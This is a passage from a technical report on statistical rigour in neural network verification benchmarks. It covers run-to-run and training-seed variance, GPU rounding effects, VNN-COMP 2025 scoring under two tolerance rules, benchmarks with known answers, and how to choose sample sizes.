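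The competition caps each benchmark at six hours, so five complete runs of one verifier take at most 30 hours per benchmark. When that is too much, Adegbindin and colleagues suggest using the extra runs only on instances that appear highly variable. A simple version runs every instance twice, repeats only those whose result changed, and estimates their p_i from the later runs alone. This shortcut slightly exaggerates the more likely outcome, because an instance with p_i = 0.9 will often be solved in both initial runs and count as fully solved. Its average estimate would be 0.97 instead of 0.9 (own calculation).

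Repeating only the failures is a much worse shortcut. In the 200-instance example, one run leaves about ten of the 20 borderline instances unsolved. A second run on those ten would prove about five of them, so the verifier would seem to improve even though its method hadn't changed. A new verifier tested only on instances the old one failed to solve has the same advantage.

Lodi and Tramontani describe an experiment by Fischetti and Monaci that shows this bias. Fischetti and Monaci selected 38 problems that CPLEX had found difficult, added a constraint that ruled out nothing and shuffled the variables. CPLEX was on average 8% to 25% faster in eight of the nine shuffled versions. The selection had favoured problems on which the original run was unlucky, so almost any change looked like an improvement.

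### An instance solved in three runs of five

For a claim about the verifier, an instance that it proved in three of five runs counts as 0.6 of a proved instance, because 0.6 is the estimated chance that a user with the same time limit would get a proof. Counting the instance as fully proved because most runs succeeded would overstate the verifier's reliability.

One sound proof is enough to show that the network satisfies a property, so the instance counts as verified even if the other four runs timed out. Similarly, a genuine counterexample from any run lowers the attack upper bound. An author who combines proofs from several runs should say so and state the total time, because five runs of 100 seconds take as long as one run of 500 seconds.

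The fractions also allow a comparison for other instances. Subtract the second verifier's fraction from the first's on every instance to get d. The lead is the average of d, and its standard error is

√(sum of (d − average d)²) / n

Suppose that, of 200 instances, d is +1 on ten, −1 on two, +0.6 on five, −0.4 on five and 0 on the rest. The sum is 9, so the lead is 4.5 percentage points. The standard error is 1.9 points, and the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 8.2 points. McNemar's test cannot use fractional values of d, so an author who prefers it should choose one run of each verifier in advance, usually the first, and report the repeats separately.

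### Why the best run misleads

The best of several runs has a higher count than a typical run, even if the verifier hasn't changed. In the example with an expected count of 110, the best of five runs averages 112.6 and the best of ten about 113.4. Comparing that best result with a single run of an equally strong verifier therefore gives the first verifier an average advantage of 1.3 percentage points with five runs, or 1.7 with ten.

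Picking the best result separately for each instance inflates the count further. A borderline instance with p_i = 0.5 has a 97% chance of being proved at least once in five runs. The combined count would average about 119.4, which is 4.7 more than the average for a single run.

Running times also vary with the random seed. Lodi and Tramontani cite a test by Mittelmann on 87 problems, in which Gurobi's geometric mean time was 43.7 seconds with the default seed and CPLEX's was 50.6. With the best of five other seeds for each problem, the times fell to 30.1 and 29.9 seconds. Comparing CPLEX's best times with Gurobi's default times would have made CPLEX appear to take 32% less time, although it took 16% more with default seeds for both.

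## Checking the effect of GPU arithmetic and hardware

Most of the leading verifiers compute their bounds on a GPU, a processor that runs thousands of small calculations at once. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can differ slightly between runs or machines. Random search and time limits can only change an answer to "unknown", but rounding can also produce a false proof or a false counterexample.

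### Why the order of addition matters

Machine-learning software usually works with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart. The sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 therefore depends on which pair the computer adds first:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the exact value of the bracket is −99,999,999. No 32-bit floating-point number has that value, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. A network layer adds hundreds or thousands of products, and adding them in a different order usually changes only the last digit or two of the sum.

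Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The function SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino et al.) gives two inputs between which the 32-bit version does. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. When the computer adds 1 to the second input, it rounds the sum up, which makes the denominator slightly too large.

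A proof about SoftSign in exact arithmetic would be correct, but the program would still violate the property. The same can happen with a whole network. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, leaves out many details of the arithmetic, so an instance with a very small margin may be robust on one computer and not on another.

### What changes the result on a GPU

Four features of GPU computing commonly change the order of additions or the rounding:

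- Atomic operations. Many threads may add their results to the same place in memory. An atomic addition keeps two threads from overwriting each other, but the threads add in whatever order they arrive, which can change from run to run.
- Kernel selection. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU. Software libraries contain several kernels for the same matrix multiplication or convolution, and each may group the additions differently. Some libraries time a few kernels first and keep the fastest, so the choice can vary even on one machine.
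- Batch size. A verifier usually computes bounds for many subproblems together. The library may choose a different kernel for 1,000 subproblems than for 10, which can change the last digits of each bound. Developers often set the batch size to suit the GPU's memory.
- Reduced precision. Many recent Nvidia GPUs offer a faster mode called TF32, which keeps only about three significant digits of each number before multiplying. In this mode, 1.0004 becomes 1.

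| Cause | Differs between runs on one machine? | Differs between machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic operations | yes | yes |
| Kernel selection | if the library times the kernels | yes |
| Batch size | if the verifier adjusts it to free memory | if the setting depends on the GPU |
| Reduced precision | no, with fixed settings | if only one GPU supports the mode |

The 2025 competition offered two types of GPU machine, one with a V100 and one with an A10G. The A10G supports TF32 and the V100 does not, so the same code could round very differently on each. Four teams chose the A10G, and three chose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The machines cost about the same to rent, but comparisons between tools run on different machines still reflect the machines' differences in speed and rounding.

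### From the last digit to the results table

Suppose a verifier computes a lower bound of 0.0000003 for one subproblem. The bound is positive, so the verifier discards the subproblem. If the verifier adds the same numbers in a different order, the bound is −0.0000002 and it has to split the subproblem again. This usually takes little extra computation, because the bounds for the two new parts are often well above zero.

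A change in the branching choice can add much more time. If two ReLU units have almost equal scores, a difference in the seventh digit can change which one the verifier splits first. One choice might lead to 4,000 subproblems and the other to 6,000. At 50 subproblems per second, the proof would take 80 or 120 seconds, so with a limit of 100 seconds the result would change from verified to unknown.

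Such changes add to the run-to-run variation of borderline instances, and the network's property is the same in both cases. Two other changes are more serious:

- The attack finds an input at which the wrong class leads by 0.0000002 on the GPU. On the organisers' computer the correct class leads by 0.0000001, so the counterexample fails.
- The lowest margin in the input region is −0.0000001, but rounding raises the verifier's computed bound to 0.0000003. The verifier then reports a proof although a counterexample exists.

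### What deterministic settings can fix

Deterministic settings make a GPU repeat the same calculations in the same order. In PyTorch, the software library that α,β-CROWN uses, a researcher can:

- call `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, which selects repeatable kernels and stops with an error if an operation has none;
- set `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False`, which stops the library from choosing convolution kernels by timing them;
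- set the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8`, which makes Nvidia's matrix library repeatable;
- fix the batch size and all random seeds.

With the same GPU and software versions, the computed bounds should then be identical on every run. The settings can make the verifier slower or increase its memory use. If every calculation takes 10% longer, a proof that took 95 seconds will take 104.5 seconds and exceed a 100-second limit. All verifiers in a comparison should therefore use the same policy.

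Even with deterministic settings, outcomes can change because of timing, and bounds can change with a different GPU, library version or batch size. If rounding caused a false proof, deterministic settings will reproduce it every time.

Turning off TF32 and using 64-bit numbers makes rounding errors much smaller, but 64-bit arithmetic is many times slower on some GPUs. Outward rounding gives a stronger guarantee. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the final bounds also hold in exact arithmetic. In a description included by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers state that the tool maintains floating-point soundness.

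A few extra runs can separate these effects:

1. Run the verifier twice on one machine and compare the first bound it computes for each instance, before any split, to the last digit. If all of these agree, a changed outcome probably comes from timing or from random choices later in the search.
2. Repeat with deterministic settings. If the differences in the bounds disappear, the order of calculation caused them.
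3. Run on the second machine with a limit on the number of subproblems instead of seconds, if the verifier allows it. This removes most of the effect of speed.
4. Recompute every counterexample, and the bounds closest to zero, in 64-bit arithmetic.

Suppose two runs on the first GPU disagree on two of 200 instances, but each run on the second GPU disagrees with each of them on nine. Run-to-run variation would explain only about two of the nine disagreements, and the change of hardware probably explains most of the rest.

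### How VNN-COMP 2025 scored the results twice

In the 2025 competition, a tool that reported a property as false had to supply an input that violated it. The organisers ran that input through the network with onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX files. They ignored the outputs the tools listed, because some were missing or differed from the recomputed values.

In earlier years, the organisers had not seen counterexamples that worked on only some machines, so they published two sets of scores. Under the zero-tolerance rule, the input had to violate the property when they recomputed the network's output. The other rule also accepted an input that missed a violation by no more than 0.000001.

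This tolerance is stricter for networks with larger scores. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.00000095 apart, so for scores in that range the tolerance covers roughly one rounding step. For scores near 0.1, it covers about 130 steps (own calculation).

| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, 1e-6 | Incorrect results, zero tolerance | Incorrect results, 1e-6 |
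|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

Accepting more counterexamples leads to more penalties because a valid counterexample refutes every claimed proof of the same property. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150 points. If one tool claimed a proof and another supplied a counterexample that only the tolerant rule accepted, the first tool's score for that property changed from +10 to −150 under that rule.

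The tolerance did not change any tool's total of falsified instances, which suggests that a near miss earned 10 points under either rule. It only affected whether the near miss also counted against another tool's proof, so under zero tolerance, opposite answers to the same instance could both earn points. On MetaRoom, a benchmark of 100 instances about camera movement, PyRAT received credit for 97 proofs and three counterexamples, while three other tools each received credit for five counterexamples. So at least two instances must have earned points for both answers.

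The published tables for each benchmark explain the changes in the totals (own calculation):

- NNV lost 19 proofs on CIFAR-100. Its points there fell from 1,900 to −1,140, and its benchmark score fell from 100 to 0.
- nnenum gained half a point without any change in its own answers, because scores are relative to the best tool's points. PyRAT had been the best on MetaRoom until it lost two proofs, which lowered the top total from 1,000 points to 990. nnenum's 510 points were then worth 51.5 instead of 51.0.
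- NeuralSAT lost 84 points on SoundnessBench, where 12 of its proofs became incorrect. It gained about 13 on CIFAR-100, because NNV no longer set the top total, and one on MetaRoom.
- SobolBox's score on safeNLP fell from 64.4 to 0 after 382 more of its proofs became incorrect.

As a result, nnenum overtook NNV for fifth place. The other tools kept their places.

### Were these rounding errors?

Under the tolerant rule, 433 more proofs count as incorrect than under the strict rule, but rounding probably didn't cause most of these errors. SobolBox, which is not claimed to be sound, produced 382 of them. Another 30 are the false proofs by NeuralSAT and CORA on SoundnessBench.

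NNV's 19 errors may have a statistical cause. One of its methods uses conformal prediction, which draws conclusions from sampled inputs. NNV's developers say this method handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition report does not specify which method NNV used on CIFAR-100. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200 instances. The counts imply that NNV claimed a proof for 19 of those 29 and for all 171 others (own calculation). Given these errors, NNV's proofs on the 71 instances that α,β-CROWN left unknown are weak evidence of robustness.

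PyRAT's two errors on MetaRoom are harder to judge, because the tolerant rule can penalise a correct proof. If the smallest margin in the input region is 0.0000005, for example, the property holds and a proof of it is correct. But another tool could submit the input with that margin as a counterexample, and the rule would accept it. The published scores do not show whether this happened to PyRAT.

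So neither rule is always right. A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing a threshold τ, such as 0.00001, that is larger than the differences measured between machines. The verifier must then prove that the margin stays above τ, and a counterexample must push the margin below −τ. The researcher counts instances that meet neither condition separately. This works with any verifier because it changes only the property file, but it doesn't guarantee soundness, since rounding errors inside a long proof could exceed τ.

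Kaulen and colleagues called for a discussion of the issue before future competitions and suggested research on counterexamples that hold on all hardware. They also plan to explore judging results against known answers, where these exist. In the longer term, they want verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A false proof can go unnoticed in a competition if no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 contest, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver. Benchmarks with known answers can be used to detect false proofs without relying on other tools.

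*SoundnessBench* contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. It trained each network to give the wrong answer at the chosen inputs, but stopped rewarding it once the wrong class led by a set amount. A larger lead would have made the counterexamples easier for attacks to find. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, but a false proof alone doesn't show whether rounding or faulty code caused it.

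In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and built 225 instances that should all be robust, so any claimed counterexample is an error. For 31 of them, they used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact distance r from the image to the nearest counterexample, then set ε to a fraction of r. At ε = 0.999 × r, several verifiers reported counterexamples that should not exist. Across all 225 instances, Marabou made five such errors, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances.

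Some of their answers are less certain than others. The fractions went as high as 0.99999. If r is 0.01, that puts ε 0.0000001 below r, a gap smaller than the error of about 0.000001 that mixed-integer solvers commonly allow by default (own calculation). To check that 22 instances with polynomial networks had no counterexample, they relied on a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which can miss one.

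They also tested instances with ε above r, where a counterexample must exist. One verifier wrongly reported proofs for some of these because of a logic error. When a property could fail in any of several ways, the program checked each way in turn but could return only the last result. More precise arithmetic would not have fixed this bug, which the developers have since corrected.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark by Manino and his co-authors, tests programs that analyse C code, including its floating-point arithmetic. Its 912 examples range from single functions to whole networks. For many of the mathematical functions, the researchers determined the correct answer by checking every possible input, which is feasible because a 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion values. Eight software verifiers answered 11% of the examples correctly and 3% incorrectly on average, so roughly one in five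 of their answers was wrong (own calculation). The result shows that analysing the actual code does not yet solve the rounding problem, although these verifiers are not the tools entered in VNN-COMP.

### Why confidence intervals do not cover these errors

False proofs bias the certified fraction, pushing it upwards in every sample. If a verifier correctly proves 55% of a population of instances and falsely claims a proof for another 2%, its expected certified fraction is 57%.

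| Instances | Expected result | 95% Wilson interval | Contains the true 55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 50.1% to 63.7% | yes |
| 10,000 | 57% | 56.0% to 58.0% | no |

The larger sample gives a narrower interval around the wrong value.

Paired tests have the same weakness, because they treat every claimed proof as genuine. Under zero tolerance on CIFAR-100, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 100. NNV claimed a proof for all but ten instances, so the instances where only one tool received credit split between 90 to 0 and 100 to 10 in NNV's favour. Even a 100 to 10 split has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, which means that two equally successful tools would be very unlikely to produce a split that uneven. Yet at least 19 of NNV's proofs contradict a counterexample.

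## Allowing for training seeds when networks are compared

A comparison of two verifiers uses the same network for both, so it doesn't matter how that network was trained. A comparison of two training methods or architectures has to allow for variation between training runs. Training starts from random weights and usually shows the data in random order, so each network is one of many that the same method could have produced. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the artifact, a single trained model, from the procedure that created it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times so that other researchers could test claims about the procedure. A certified fraction from one network describes only that artifact, however many images the verifier checked.

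Fixing the seed does not solve the problem. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reports an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights made two networks disagree as much as two independent runs would. Jordan replicated this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Rounding on a GPU can also produce noticeably different networks from the same seed, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

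### Ten networks that differ only in the seed

Le and Cao measured how the training seed affects provable robustness. They trained ten small ResNet4 image classifiers on MNIST, and ten more to detect frost in NASA images of the surface of Mars. The networks for each dataset differed only in the seed, which ran from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to verify every network on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

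Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars Frost, but the certified fractions varied far more. To see whether a seed that gives good results on some images also does so on others, Le and Cao split the images into two halves of 50 and correlated the ten networks' results between the two halves. The last column below is this report's own calculation, which is explained later.

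| Dataset | ε | Mean certified fraction | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves | Standard deviation without image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 98.9% | 22.2 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 98.6% | 28.8 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 96.6% | 20.3 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 83.4% | 5.7 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 41.6% | 3.8 |
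| Mars Frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 31.1% | 4.1 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 45.5% | 5.0 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 57.6% | 5.1 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 73.3% | 10.9 |

Accuracy varied much less, partly because of how the experiment was designed. Le and Cao stopped training each network as soon as its test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars Frost, so all the accuracies ended up just above the threshold. A fixed training length would probably have given a wider spread, but that spread is very unlikely to have approached 29 points. Two MNIST networks with nearly the same test accuracy can still differ greatly in how much a verifier can prove about them.

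An attack upper bound for each of the ten networks would help to show whether the less provable ones are also less robust.

### The comparison with published gains

Le and Cao compare these spreads with the eleven papers in their survey, whose largest gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points. They use a chi-square test to ask whether the true standard deviation between seeds exceeds a given gain. If k certified fractions come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ₀, and s is their observed standard deviation, then

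(k − 1)s²/σ₀²

follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For MNIST at ε = 0.007 and a gain of 9.85 points, this is 9 × 28.9²/9.85² = 77.5, and Le and Cao report a p-value of 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. For Mars Frost they report p = 0.17 against the gain of 9.85 points and p = 0.046 against the second-largest gain, 8.5 points. They conclude that most published gains are probably no larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which makes the gains unconvincing.

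The MNIST result is beyond doubt, even though the normal distribution fits poorly. (A standard deviation of 28.9 points is what networks spread evenly between 0% and 100% would give.) The Mars Frost result is weak, because its p-value of 0.046 is for the most extreme of six cases. Le and Cao tested the largest spread, 11.8 points at ε = 0.0009, and the other five are all 6.3 points or less.

The standard deviation of one network is also the wrong yardstick for a gain. If each method has a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference between two methods has a standard error of

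σ × √(2/k)

when the author averages k networks of each. With one network each, this is 1.41σ, so the comparison with σ is too lenient. Two equally good methods would then differ by more than σ about 48% of the time. With five networks each it is 0.63σ, and with ten 0.45σ, so a gain smaller than σ can be well established if enough seeds support it.

The measured effect of training seeds also depends on ε. On MNIST, the mean certified fraction falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to ε, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points near ε = 0.007 corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001 in ε, or 14%. On Mars Frost, the standard deviation of 5.9 points at ε = 0.0006 corresponds to a shift of about 0.0001, or 17% (own calculation). As a percentage of ε, seeds therefore matter about equally on the two datasets. The MNIST figures are larger mostly because a 1% change in ε moves the certified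 fraction by about 2 points there, compared with about 0.35 points on Mars Frost. Reporting several values of ε avoids relying on a single one where seed effects look huge because the certified fraction is falling steeply, or almost absent because nearly everything is provable.

### Seed variation in certified training

The most serious objection is that Le and Cao trained their networks only to classify correctly. Most of the surveyed papers propose certified training, in which the training loss rewards provable robustness. Ordinary training does not control provable robustness, so it can vary from seed to seed. It would probably vary less when training targets it directly.

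*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained networks with six certified-training methods on five combinations of dataset and ε, using three seeds for each. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses interval arithmetic to bound the worst-case loss over the input region and trains the network to reduce that bound. The other five combine IBP with tighter bounds or with attacks. Across the 30 combinations of method, dataset and ε, the standard deviation of certified accuracy between seeds ranged from 0.03 to 0.68 percentage points, with a median of about 0.2.

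Three seeds give a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it, so an observed standard deviation of 0.5 points is compatible with a true one of 3 points. Pooling the six methods gives a more precise estimate if their true standard deviations are similar. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the pooled standard deviation is 0.42 points, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.70 (own calculation), which is far below anything Le and Cao observed.

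The number of images doesn't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues used whole test sets of 10,000 images, but using only 100 could add at most about 5 points of noise, not 20 or more. The training objective is the most likely cause, although the two experiments also differ in architecture and in how training ended. Training the same network with and without a certified loss, with ten seeds each, would show whether the objective is responsible.

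Other work supports the same conclusion in less detail. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* retrained its best configurations with three seeds and found a largest standard deviation of about 0.5 points. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced the MTL-IBP method, repeated one benchmark three more times to indicate the variability. *SoundnessBench* retrained its networks with four more seeds and found that the number of hidden counterexamples was largely stable.

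If the surveyed methods vary as little as those of Mao and colleagues, seed variation is unlikely to explain most of the gains in the survey. Even at the highest observed standard deviation, 0.68 points, the 95% margin for a difference between two single networks is 1.9 points, slightly less than the smallest gain of 2.04. This only partly defends those papers, because each gain is the largest that its paper reports, and some of the papers use other kinds of network and certificate, whose results may vary by different amounts.

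When gains are small, averaging over seeds can change how methods rank. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the main results of Mao and colleagues rank the methods differently from their averages over three seeds.

| Method | Certified accuracy, main result | Average of three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 35.41% | 35.23% | 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.34% | 34.97% | 0.62 |
| IBP | 35.28% | 34.99% | 0.28 |
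| TAPS | 35.25% | 34.89% | 0.40 |
| STAPS | 35.11% | 35.32% | 0.25 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.59% | 32.49% | 0.18 |

STAPS moves from fifth place to first. The top five are within half a point of one another in both columns, so neither ranking of them is very reliable. Only CROWN-IBP's last place is reliable, because it trails the others by more than 2 points.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* treats a difference from earlier results as significant if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest observed standard deviation. Setting a threshold is sensible, but this one is loose. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, single runs of two equal methods will differ by more than 0.5 points about 48% of the time, and a 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 1.4 points. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, the 0.5-point threshold gives a false-alarm rate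 of about 8%.

Tuning makes results from unusually good seeds more likely to be reported, because a search that trains each of 100 configurations once and keeps the best favours those that happened to train well. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* retrained its selected configurations, some were worse than others on both ordinary and certified accuracy, although none had been during the search. An author should therefore choose the configuration first, then train new networks with seeds not used in the search and report their average.

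### Does a lucky seed stay lucky?

Suppose ten networks get different certified fractions on the same 100 images. Some of the differences would persist on other images, and some arise only because a network happens to do well on these. Jordan proves that, on average, the variance between seeds on a finite test set overstates the variance of the networks' true error rates. The same proof works for certified fractions, since each instance also scores 1 or 0.

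In the extreme case, the networks are all equally good and succeed on different images independently. The formula for borderline instances then applies, where p_i is the share of training runs that give a network the verifier can prove robust at image i. For 100 images, the standard deviation is at most 5 points. Jordan found that ordinary accuracy comes close to this case. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times and compared the runs on two 5,000-image halves of the test set. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were, on average, only 0.02 points better than the mean of all runs on the other half. The standard deviation on the full test set was 0.149 points, compared with 0.145 expected under independence, and he estimated that the true variance between networks was about a twentieth of the observed variance.

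The opposite is true of certified fractions on MNIST. Their standard deviation is 28.9 points, far above the 5-point limit, and the correlation between halves is 98.6%, so the networks with high certified fractions really are easier to verify.

On Mars Frost the correlation drops to 31.1% at ε = 0.0006, and Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may fail to generalise. This is true of the ranking they observed, but with only 50 images in each half, the correlation would be low even if the networks had stable differences. If V is the true variance between networks and N is the noise variance in each half, the expected correlation is about V/(V + N). If the true and noise standard deviations are both 5 points, the expected correlation is only 50%. On MNIST, where the true spread is over 20 points, the same noise would barely lower the correlation.

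Combining the two halves of the images halves the noise variance, so a correlation of r between halves implies that a share 2r/(1 + r) of the variance on all 100 images is genuine. For r = 31.1% the share is 47%, which reduces the standard deviation from 5.9 to 4.1 points. The last column of the first table applies this correction throughout. With only ten networks, the correlation estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −40% to 79%, so the data don't show that seed differences on Mars Frost are mostly noise.

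A company that will install one network can reasonably train ten with different seeds and pick the one with the highest certified fraction. On MNIST, this would bring a large and lasting improvement. The company should then report the certified fraction on new images, because the fraction on the images used to pick the network tends to be too high. In a paper about a training method, the best of ten seeds is not a fair summary, because a reader who trains one network should expect the average.

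### Analysing k seeds on n shared images

The usual design trains k networks per method and verifies all of them on the same n images. For one method, the average certified fraction has

variance = V_seed/k + V_image/n + V_mix/(kn)

V_seed measures how much the networks differ in their overall rates, and V_image measures how much the images differ in how often networks succeed on them. V_mix covers the remaining variation, such as a network that fails on an easy image and succeeds on a hard one. Using more seeds does not reduce the V_image term.

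That term is large because networks tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six networks, each trained with a different method, certified each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255. None certified 2,350 of the images and all six certified 4,311. If the networks' results were independent, the expected counts would be about 35 and 507. The correlation between two networks' results on the same image is about 0.68. Using the design effect for clustered instances, 600 results from six networks on 100 images carry about as much information as 136 independent results (own calculation).

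When two methods share the images, most of this variation cancels. For each image, let a be the share of method A's networks on which the verifier succeeds, b the same share for method B, and d = a − b. The lead is the average of d, and

squared standard error = (s_A² + s_B²)/k + v/n − (w_A + w_B)/(kn)

Here s_A is the standard deviation of method A's k certified fractions, v is the variance of d across the images, and w_A is the average of a(1 − a) × k/(k − 1) over the images. The quantities s_B and w_B are defined the same way for method B. The last term is subtracted so that the V_mix variation, which is in both of the first two terms, is counted only once. If the claim covers only the listed images, or if the verifier ran on the whole test set that the claim is about, only the first term remains.

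In an invented comparison, methods A and B each use five seeds and 200 images. The verifier proves 118, 120, 121, 124 and 127 images on A's networks, and 112, 113, 115, 119 and 121 on B's. A averages 61% and B averages 58%, a lead of 3 percentage points. The results sorted by image are as follows.

| Images | A's networks verified | B's networks verified | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
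| 10 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +0.4 |
| 10 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +0.4 |
| 10 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −0.4 |
| 69 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. The standard deviations between seeds are 1.77 points for A and 1.94 for B. The first term is (1.77² + 1.94²)/5 = 1.38.
2. The variance of d is 0.0192. Divided by 200 and converted to squared percentage points, it gives 0.96.
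3. The averages w_A and w_B are 0.0325 and 0.05, so the last term is 0.0825/1,000, or 0.83 squared points.
4. The squared standard error is 1.38 + 0.96 − 0.83 = 1.51, and the standard error is 1.23 points.

With so few seeds, 1.96 is too small a multiplier. The t distribution with 2k − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom gives 2.31, so the 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points. Ignoring the variation between seeds would give an interval of 1.1 to 4.9 points, which is too narrow.

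Comparing one network per method would have left the result partly to chance. Of the 25 ways to pair one of A's networks with one of B's, A leads in 21, B leads in three and one is a tie. A's apparent lead ranges from −1.5 to 7.5 points.

Sellam and colleagues offer a more general method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which also works for measures other than simple fractions. It draws k seeds with replacement, separately draws n images with replacement, and recomputes the lead. These steps are repeated many times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. With only five seeds, there are very few values to draw from, so the formula with the t distribution is better for small k.

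The number of seeds a comparison needs depends mainly on how much the results vary from seed to seed. The margins below are 95% margins of error for one network's lead over another, in percentage points (own calculation). They leave out the variation between images.

| Standard deviation between seeds | 3 seeds each | 5 seeds each | 10 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (certified training, CIFAR-10) | ±1.0 | ±0.6 | ±0.4 |
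| 6 (typical of Mars Frost) | ±13.6 | ±8.8 | ±5.6 |
| 28.9 (MNIST, ε = 0.007) | ±65.5 | ±42.1 | ±27.2 |

### Paired seeds

Sellam and colleagues call a design paired when both versions are derived from the same trained model. The seed variation that the two versions share then cancels in the comparison, as shared image difficulty does. Giving two architectures the same seed number does not pair them, because they use the same random numbers in different places.

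Le and Cao's ten networks are the baseline in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (2026), which tests whether pruning (removing the smallest weights) makes a network easier to verify. For each pruning level, Le and Cao pruned all ten networks and retrained them. On MNIST at ε = 0.007, the average certified fraction was 54.3% without pruning, 59.7% with 40% of the weights removed and 16.6% with 80% removed. They conclude that lightly pruned networks outperform unpruned ones.

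In an unpaired analysis, the 5.4-point gain from light pruning has a standard error of 12.5 points, so it is no evidence of an improvement. The 37.7-point loss from heavy pruning has a standard error of 10.2 points and a p-value of about 0.003 (own calculation). The 5.4-point gain could still be significant at the 5% level in a paired analysis, but with ten pairs, the correlation between the certified fractions of parent and pruned networks would have to be at least 0.97. Publishing the ten pairs of certified fractions would let readers check this correlation.

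## Choosing how many instances to verify

Benchmarks are small because proofs take a long time. Kaulen and colleagues note that the 2025 competition's six-hour cap allows six instances of one hour each, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The safeNLP benchmark has room for 1,080 instances because each has a 20-second limit.

Time limits give the maximum running time, and the actual time can be far lower. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) lists GPU times for several benchmarks. α,β-CROWN took 1.26 hours for 980 instances of a small convolutional network, or about 5 seconds per instance, and solved all but one. On the Marabou benchmark, it took 51.7 hours for 500 instances, or about 370 seconds per instance, and solved 193. Because running times vary this much, a short trial run is worth doing before fixing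 a sample size.

Compute time grows with the number of networks a study covers. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, used 558 GPU-hours to check 100 images on each of 27 CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per image. Achieving a margin of error of 3 percentage points for each network would have required 1,067 images per network and about 6,000 GPU-hours.

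### Sample size for one certified fraction

The margin of a 95% Wald interval is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting it equal to a chosen half-width w and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/w²

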